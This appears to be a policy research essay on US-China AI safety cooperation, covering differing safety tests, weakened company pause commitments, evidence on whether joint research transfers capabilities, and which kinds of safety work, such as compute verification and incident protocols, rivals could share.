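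The institute then tested existing models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or for carrying out uncontrolled AI research either. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons.

### Shared concerns and different tests

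U.S. and Chinese government and company documents describe many of the same AI risks. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 such documents in their original languages. They marked each passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI, then graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. For example, overlap was strong on the need to tell users how a system works.

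The method has some limits. Two researchers graded each overlap separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, but the team didn't measure how often different people would have marked the same passages. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the team relied heavily on an order by President Biden that President Trump later cancelled. The team collected the documents in April 2024, before the Seoul summit and before most companies published safety frameworks, so the study shows that the two countries already had similar concerns by then. This makes it harder to credit later exchanges for the similarity.

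In an earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) looked for public statements by senior experts and officials and found people in both countries who worried that AI could rapidly improve itself or escape human control. Because they deliberately searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, they could show that such views existed but not how common they were. They also say that their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive.

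Shared safety language can mislead. A 2024 Chinese standard called for developers to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and it also listed content that violates "core socialist values" among the main risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a later set of requirements, under which a developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. The questions cover 31 risks, with political risks listed first. In sample questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power.

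A Chinese company could therefore keep a promise to "red-team" its model by checking whether it criticises the government. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December commitments contributed to these requirements, and China Media Project concludes that the signatories probably meant this kind of testing by "safety". That conclusion goes a little too far, because the ten companies knew about the political tests but could have intended to run others as well. The commitments also mention research on advanced risks, which would be odd if the companies cared only about censorship.

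Finding out whether two developers follow the same practice would require comparing their test questions, the results that would make them delay a release, and cases in which they actually delayed one. Chinese developers have published little of this information. American developers publish many of their tests, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that their limits are rarely numerical.

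### Do companies with more foreign ties do more?

Nobody appears to have measured whether developers with more foreign-trained leaders or foreign coauthors have better safety practices. The index grades only three Chinese companies and leaves out Moonshot and Tencent, two of the most interesting cases because returnees hold senior positions there.

Three companies are far too few to test statistically for a correlation between foreign ties and safety scores. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, and this one would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With all 17 signatories of the Chinese commitments, it would have to exceed 0.48. A researcher would need about 85 companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3, and far fewer companies than that build advanced models.

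Individual companies give little support to the idea that research ties change safety practices. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, regularly sends people to international safety meetings and answered the index's survey. Its chief executive also signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. No leader of the American companies in the index signed that statement. Alibaba did not sign either text or answer the survey. Yet the two companies' scores differ by only 0.01, and neither has published a safety framework. Zhipu's foreign contacts seem to have led it to endorse more safety norms than Alibaba, but not to adopt more by June 2026.

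Mistral is an even clearer example of the limits of contact. Its three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, it signed the Seoul commitments, and no political rivalry separates it from American researchers. It still scored lower than every Chinese company. xAI also recruited from leading American laboratories and did worse than Zhipu and Alibaba. Close ties to careful developers are evidently not enough to make a company take precautions its leaders don't think are worthwhile.

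Shanghai AI Lab is the best evidence that research ties had an influence. Its leader, Zhou Bowen, earned his doctorate in Colorado and worked at IBM for more than a decade. Concordia AI, the lab's partner on the framework, has close contacts with foreign safety researchers. Chinese companies could read the same American frameworks online, and CAICT pointed them out, but the companies in the index did not publish their own. This suggests that public documents were not enough and that working closely with people who understood them helped.

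But the institute also had different incentives from Alibaba. It depends more on the state than on sales, so publishing a strict framework would do it less harm. It may also have chosen to work with Concordia AI because its leaders already cared about catastrophic risks. The fairest comparison would be with another state-backed laboratory that had similar leaders and funding but no such partner.

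### Laws, customers and copying

Chinese law explains Chinese companies' behaviour fairly well. Developers register public models with the internet regulator and pass tests of their content, as the law requires. No binding national rule explicitly requires them to assess catastrophic risks, and by June 2026 the companies in the index had published little about them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own.

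If this is right, a change in Chinese law could do more than many meetings between scientists. Official guidance is moving in that direction. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025, discusses catastrophic risks and open models in more depth than the first, and officials released a third version in September 2026. The framework is not binding, but Chinese companies often follow official guidance early because it tends to become law. Scientists with foreign ties may influence this guidance. If so, their ties would affect companies indirectly, and comparing companies would not reveal that effect.

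American companies have legal reasons to publish frameworks too. Five of them published fuller versions as deadlines under American state and European laws approached. The first frameworks came out before these laws, so the idea can't have come from them, but the laws may be why reluctant companies adopted it.

Customers abroad could also push Chinese developers towards foreign practices, but there is little sign of this so far. Companies can sign a European code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it, and xAI has signed the part on safety. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have taken no public position on it. Many Chinese models are free to download, so foreign users have less power over the developers than paying customers would.

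The simplest explanation for the wording of the December commitments is that it was copied from public documents. A drafter in Beijing could have worked directly from the Seoul text. The Seoul organisers' approach to Chinese companies may still have led those companies to pay more attention to the text, but the wording alone can't show whether it did.

### Practices that moved from China to the United States

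The open release of models is the practice that most clearly moved towards the United States. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released a powerful open model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open release. OpenAI published two open models that August. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) finds that the two governments are converging in their support for such models, although American laboratories still keep their best ones closed.

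Competition explains OpenAI's open release better than research ties do, because OpenAI could see how popular DeepSeek's model was without talking to its developers. Open release is also not clearly a safety practice, and Bengio and Fu Ying disagreed about its dangers.

Government testing before release looks more like a safety practice that could have come from China, which already requires it. In June 2026 an American executive order began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyberattack capabilities. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this process as voluntary and incomplete, and the process covers hacking rather than political content. New models had also given American officials their own reason to act.

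### Looser promises under competition

American companies have also withdrawn some of their strongest promises. Anthropic had promised to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and one said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". By June, Anthropic and OpenAI supported the option of a pause, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

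There is less evidence that Chinese companies have loosened their safeguards, because they had published fewer promises to withdraw. DeepSeek's absence from the renewed commitments may be a retreat, but the company could have had other reasons. Several people told the Asia Society that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety tests. This is plausible, since a lab with few chips will probably use them to improve its next model first, but anyone who wants the limits lifted would also have a reason to make this claim.

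Rivalry with China is probably not the main reason American AI companies weakened their safety promises. OpenAI and Anthropic compete most directly with each other and with Google. The three companies employ people who know one another well, but they still weakened their promises one after another, and this close contact may have made each change easier to copy.

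## Do joint AI projects mainly transfer capabilities, and which safety work can rivals share?

Critics of research ties between the United States and China think joint AI projects mostly make a rival more powerful, whatever the participants intend. The evidence that these projects spread technical skill is much stronger than the evidence that they spread caution. It is harder to show that ending them would keep much from a rival, since university researchers in both countries publish most of what they discover. Some kinds of safety work reveal far less than others, so a government can allow some joint safety work without allowing all of it.

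### What joint papers gain

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 5.4 million AI papers and 363,000 AI scientists from 2000 to 2020. In 2018, only about 6 per cent of the papers led from either the United States or China had a coauthor in the other country. People who had moved between the two countries wrote many of these joint papers. Scientists who moved from the United States to China wrote about 55 per cent of their later papers with someone in America, compared with 3 per cent for similar scientists in China who had not made that move.

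Joint papers tend to have more authors and come from stronger institutions, which would bring them more citations anyway. AlShebli and colleagues therefore compared each joint paper with others from the same year that had the same number of authors and a last author at the same institution. (In AI the last author usually heads the laboratory, so they treated that person's country as the one leading the paper.) These are the average citations in the first two years for papers published from 2015 to 2018:

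| | With a coauthor in the other country | Without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led from the United States | 13.69 | 8.61 | 59% |
| Led from China | 9.52 | 6.16 | 55% |

In earlier years, only the Chinese side clearly gained. From 2007 to 2011, Chinese-led papers with American coauthors received roughly 85 to 120 per cent more citations than those without them. American-led papers showed no statistically significant citation gain from Chinese coauthors until 2015. A critic could reasonably conclude that Chinese researchers spent a decade learning from Americans and became valuable partners only once they had caught up.

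But citations are a rough measure of capability. A joint paper's authors have colleagues in the world's two largest AI communities, so it may reach more people who might cite it. Scientists may also save their best ideas for partners abroad, because working across a twelve-hour time difference is worth the trouble only for a promising project. AlShebli and colleagues tested the second explanation on joint papers by South Koreans and Canadians, who face a similar time difference, and found no gain in citations. They had only 169 matched papers led from Canada and 103 from South Korea, but they would probably have detected a gain as large as 55 per cent. The test does not rule out the first explanation, because South Korea and Canada have much smaller research communities.

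### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft Research Asia is a better example of how skill spreads, because people worked there together for years. Bill Gates set it up in 1998, when few people thought of China as a technological power. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *AI's Regulatory Future* describes it as one of the first big AI interactions between the United States and China. Young Chinese engineers could learn from experienced researchers without leaving Beijing. Bucknall and colleagues note that its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

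The laboratory's best-known invention, the residual network of 2015, solved a general problem in training. A neural network passes data through a series of layers, and researchers had found that adding more layers eventually made a network harder to train. In a residual network, a group of layers computes only a change to its input and adds that change to the input:

output = *x* + F(*x*)

Here *x* is the input and F(*x*) is the change. If no change would help, the layers can learn to make F(*x*) close to zero and pass the input on as it is. This let Kaiming He and his team train networks with more than a hundred layers. The method purely improves capability, since it helps a network that recognises tumours and one that guides a missile equally well.

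Both countries benefited. Microsoft is an American company, the team published its method, and the language models that American companies sell today use the same kind of shortcut. Kaiming He later moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in the United States.

The history of this laboratory is therefore good evidence that close contact spreads capability. It is poor evidence that contact fails to spread safety norms, because nobody was testing AI models for dangerous abilities in 1998 or 2015, so the staff had no such practice to pass on.

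### Papers with Chinese defence institutions

Some critics care more about who employs the Chinese coauthors of a joint paper than about how many citations it receives. For *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Republican staff found 8,829 papers from about ten years that disclosed Pentagon funding and had a coauthor at a Chinese institution. Of these, 695 were on AI and autonomous systems, and more than 2,000 had a coauthor directly affiliated with China's "defense research and industrial base".

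The committee defines this base broadly. It includes the armed forces, weapons manufacturers, companies such as Huawei, and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities with long histories of military research. It also covers about 60 universities that a Chinese defence agency helps to supervise, among them Tsinghua and Peking University. The committee therefore counts a mathematician at Tsinghua the same as a missile engineer. The Pentagon typically gave a grant to an American researcher, who then worked with others, so it did not necessarily pay the Chinese coauthors.

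The committee's total of "more than 2,000" papers for the decade is also hard to reconcile with a study it cites. In that study, Navy investigators found more than 2,500 papers with defence-linked partners between 2019 and 2024, among about 5,000 that three Pentagon funding offices had supported. Those years fall within the committee's decade, so its total should be at least as high. Either the committee and the investigators used different definitions or searches, or the committee's figure considerably understates the total.

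A year later, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* identified about 1,400 Pentagon-supported papers with Chinese partners from June 2023 to June 2025. It says that over 700 involved defence-linked institutions and that the papers drew on over 300 grants. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives about 800 defence-linked papers, while The Independent reported some 700 grants worth more than $2.5 billion. That sum is the value of the grants, not what the Pentagon spent on the joint papers, since a single grant often pays for many papers and several people's salaries.

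A narrower definition would make such counts easier to interpret. California Insider's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* describes a study limited to 45 laboratories that the Chinese government acknowledges as defence laboratories. CRSI (2026), a research-security organisation, lists such laboratories by name, so readers can check whether each belongs there. It is much harder for an American to justify writing a paper with a defence laboratory than working with a large university.

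The committee's argument about tacit knowledge is serious whatever the right count is. American policy generally lets scientists work with anyone on unclassified research they intend to publish, but the committee argues that doing the work teaches people things that never appear in the paper. It also points out that the rules are inconsistent, because an American company needs a licence to send certain technologies to a blacklisted Chinese university, yet an American professor may help the same university develop something more advanced.

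The committee's best evidence for this comes from materials science. It obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering that says a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. The academy may have exaggerated to flatter the people involved, but it had no obvious reason to invent the benefit.

The AI case is less clear. An AI scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, received at least $30 million in American federal grants over three decades. By late 2020 he had moved to China, where he founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute has recruited more than 30 scientists trained at leading American and British universities, according to the committee. This is a large transfer of skill, but it happened mainly because people moved, which a ban on joint papers would not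 have prevented. The institute also favours methods that learn from small amounts of data, whereas the best-known Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, depend on very large datasets.

### What happened when ties broke

If research ties spread capability, breaking them should reduce it. The First World War is the most drastic example of such a break. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, scientists on the Allied and German sides received each other's journals late and stopped meeting at conferences. The Allies boycotted German scientists for years after the war.

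Citations to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations to research from home. Citations to the other camp's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists had probably lost access to new work rather than refused to acknowledge it.

Iaria and colleagues then compared fields by how much they had depended on foreign research. American biochemists had relied on leading work from the other camp, and American biologists on work from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Both groups were in the same country during the war, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the gap. Scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research lost at least twice as much as those who had depended on the top 3 per cent.

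This is strong evidence that scientists need foreign knowledge, but the war interrupted the supply of papers as well as personal contact. Today a Chinese scientist who lost every American coauthor could still read most American papers the day they appeared.

American restrictions after 2018 are a closer match. Under the China Initiative and related investigations, American scientists became more reluctant to work with Chinese partners, but journals continued to circulate. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had often written papers with Americans but never with Europeans to those who had often written with Europeans but never with Americans. The first group's citations fell by 6 per cent relative to the second group's, and its papers in leading journals fell by about 9 per cent. The declines were largest among the most productive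 researchers.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that without the restrictions, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. However, they put the loss across all Chinese papers at only 4 per cent, and China's output kept rising. Some of the fall in citations may be because these researchers had fewer American friends to cite them, but that would not as easily explain why they published less in leading journals.

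*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) looked at Chinese scientists who had mainly built on American papers, whether or not they had written any with Americans. After 2016, Chinese papers cited recent American work 10 to 12 per cent less than before, relative to British work. But scientists who had relied on American papers published about as many papers as those who had relied on British ones. This is consistent with Aghion and colleagues, who also found only a small effect on the number of papers. Losing a coauthor seems to have reduced the quality of a scientist's work more than the amount.

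The restrictions also hurt American science. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines investigations that the National Institutes of Health began in 2018. It uses the records of more than 113,000 scientists to compare Americans who had worked with partners in China with Americans whose foreign partners were elsewhere. Those with partners in China became less productive, especially when measured by citations. In the fields most affected, both countries published less in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world, according to Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*.

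Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States published 2 to 6 per cent less after 2016 than similar colleagues. Ethnically Chinese students also became 15 per cent less likely to start a doctorate there, and more likely to choose another English-speaking country. The same shift appeared among students who did not come from China, which suggests that a hostile atmosphere, as well as particular rules, put people off.

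A government that cared only about its lead might still accept these losses if its rival lost more. Aghion and colleagues think each affected researcher lost about as much in either country, but China may have lost more in total because more Chinese researchers had American partners (146,000 in 2018) than the other way round (99,000). The American lead might not last, though, if the United States also lost students who would have stayed and worked there. These studies cover science in general or medical research, not AI. They measure papers and citations, so they can't show whether scientists who lost foreign colleagues became less careful.

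### What would cutting ties prevent?

Ending a joint project denies a rival only what it could not get another way. Suppose an American and a Chinese university develop a faster training method together in January and publish it in June. If the Americans could have developed it alone, the Chinese team would have read about it in June anyway, so the collaboration gave that team a five-month head start and some tacit knowledge. If the Americans needed their Chinese partners, both countries would have had the method later or not at all without the project.

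Open models make it even easier to benefit from a rival's work without meeting anyone, and a ban on coauthorship would not affect their use. Of the NeurIPS papers that WIRED analysed, 106 with Chinese authors used Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, and 63 with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen. That makes 169 uses, compared with 141 papers coauthored by researchers in the two countries, although some papers may appear in more than one count. By January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026).

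Restricting joint research would also do little to protect the most valuable secrets. Leading American companies keep their best models and many of their training methods to themselves, so a university professor who works with a colleague in Beijing usually has no access to them. A rival would probably learn more by hiring one of the companies' engineers or stealing a model's weights.

Cutting ties would mainly prevent the slow kind of learning that happened at Microsoft Research Asia. This would benefit a country that wants to keep its lead, especially where the work depends on equipment and practical skill, as in making chips or weapons materials. The benefit should be smaller in university AI research, where people publish their code. In Local 10's *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology a boost, House GOP says* (2024), Abigail Coplin, a critic of the House investigation,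 warns that treating too much research as a security matter does harm. She thinks the loss of personal contact is already contributing to worse relations between the US and China.

A broad ban would also end many of the ties most likely to help with safety. Tsinghua and Peking University, which the committee counts as defence-linked, helped found China's AI safety association, and Tsinghua employs several of the scientists who attend international safety meetings. In 2025 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to deny federal science funding to researchers who work with institutions that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. If officials applied the committee's broad definition, an American could lose a grant for writing a paper on incident reporting with someone at Tsinghua.

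### How safety research can make models more capable

Limiting cooperation to safety does not fully answer the critics, because some safety methods, such as learning from human feedback, also make models more useful. In that method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. A common formula is

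P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for outputs that differ too much from the original model's.

This procedure teaches a model to give whatever kind of answer raters prefer, whether that means refusing to explain how to make a bomb or following instructions and solving the problem. When OpenAI tested the method in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to those of an ordinary model with 175 billion. Two laboratories that developed such a method together to prevent harmful answers would therefore both have a much more useful product.

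Safety work can also make a technology easier to use for dangerous purposes. An army will hesitate to rely on a model that fails to follow orders or behaves unpredictably. If researchers make the model more reliable, the army may use it.

How much a rival gains depends on what it already knows. Chinese developers have used human feedback for years, so an American who explained the basic method to them would teach them almost nothing. The worry about transferring capabilities applies mainly to new methods, which are also the ones safety researchers most want to discuss.

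### Four risks and four kinds of safety work

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to judge particular projects. They ask whether a project could make the most advanced models more capable, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do deliberate harm. They then apply these questions to four kinds of safety work:

| | More capable models | Extra help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Deliberate harm |
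|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system | Unlikely if it only confirms what the developer knows | Unlikely, unless a check reveals something new | Inspectors may see chips and security systems | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Shared protocols: agreed rules and standards | Unlikely, because they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable if the rules stay general | No direct access to systems, but states may bend standards in their favour |
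| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Possible, because general tools have many uses | Possible, but partners could see unusual use | Possible if it builds on national systems | Partners could misuse computers or insert flaws |
| Evaluations: testing what models can do | Mostly indirect, as developers chase high scores | Possible, because testing methods can improve performance | Likely for tests of hacking or weapons | Partners may gain access to models and test systems |

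They judge verification and shared protocols to be easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations. Their case for verification is that confirming a fact reveals less than discovering one. Confirming that a developer trained a model on the data it declared shows only that the declaration was true, whereas working out the training data independently may reveal something the developer wanted to hide. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the other side would see.

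Protocols are easy to share because writing them mostly involves agreeing on how to use knowledge that both sides already have. American and Chinese experts could, for instance, define an AI incident and settle which details a country should report and to whom. They could also write a standard for protecting model weights without describing any company's defences.

Infrastructure is harder to share because a large computer used for safety experiments could also train a better model. Testing software such as Britain's Inspect is an exception, since it reveals little about any country's systems. An international network of AI safety institutes used Inspect and a similar Singaporean tool, Moonshot, in a trial of joint testing.

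Evaluations are hard to share safely, partly because testers look for ways to improve a model's performance in order to find out the most it can do. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since put that instruction into their products. A good test of whether a model can design a pathogen could also help someone trying to build such a model measure their progress. Tests for false or biased answers are safer to share, but they do not address the dangers that worry governments most.

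### One project, four risks

Suppose an American and a Chinese university want to build a device that checks how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The total is

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × time

Running at 40 per cent of top speed for 30 days, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second would do about 10^25 operations in total. Suppose the two governments have agreed on a limit of 2 × 10^25, and the device must show whether a developer stayed below it.

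Counting operations does not make a model any better, so the project is unlikely to advance AI in general.

It could still help one side more than the other. The share of top speed a developer achieves shows how good its engineers are. A rival that learned a competitor had reached 60 per cent would know this was possible and might try to work out how. The device should therefore hide the individual figures and report only whether the total was below the limit.

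The universities would also have to protect information about chips and data centres. They could design the device using older chips that both countries can buy, which would reveal no current secrets. Installing it in a working data centre would be riskier, because inspectors might see the newest hardware and how the company guards it. A device that works without details of the chip would reduce this risk.

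The most serious danger is a hidden flaw. If one partner secretly made the device count only half of all operations, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would appear as 1.5 × 10^25 and pass. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Software that writes mathematical proofs may also help. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. But inspectors could not tell from a proof about the software whether someone had tampered with the hardware or trained the model on chips in another building. They would also have to check where new chips went.

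The universities could probably build and publish a prototype at little risk to either country. Putting it into real data centres would need a separate decision by the two governments, because most of the secrets are there.

### What the governments have chosen to share

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later research. The same thing can make cooperation both low-risk and low-value. For example, a rival learns little about building AI from a protocol that contains only what both sides already know, and may also learn little about safety. Work on verification could be more valuable, because so few AI safety practices are developed enough for outsiders to check compliance. But the methods are at an early stage, and a government might want them working before it signs an agreement that depends on them.

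Rivals can also compete for advantage through protocols. Bucknall and colleagues mention that Chinese organisations have pushed through international telecommunications standards that suited them and then enforced those standards on foreign companies in China. The researchers regard this as an exception, but a standard for safe AI that favoured one country's companies would quickly lose the other country's support.

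In 2026 the American and Chinese governments chose to pursue a channel for reporting AI incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models. The channel is one of the easier areas for cooperation because it depends on a shared protocol, while exchanging testing methods is one of the harder ones. The two governments may still be right to try the exchange, because both fear that terrorists could use a powerful model, and better tests in either country would reduce that danger. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua also sees growing agreement among developers, noting that the heads of DeepSeek and Google DeepMind have spoken publicly about preparing for much more powerful AI.

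The two sides could reduce the risk by sharing software for running tests while keeping secret the questions about weapons and the best ways to draw out a model's abilities. Early experiments suggest that one party can run another's test in a secure system without seeing the questions. The two sides could also start with public tests. Anthropic and Zhipu have both run the hacking test CyberGym, so experts from the two countries could discuss what score should delay a release without giving each other a new test.
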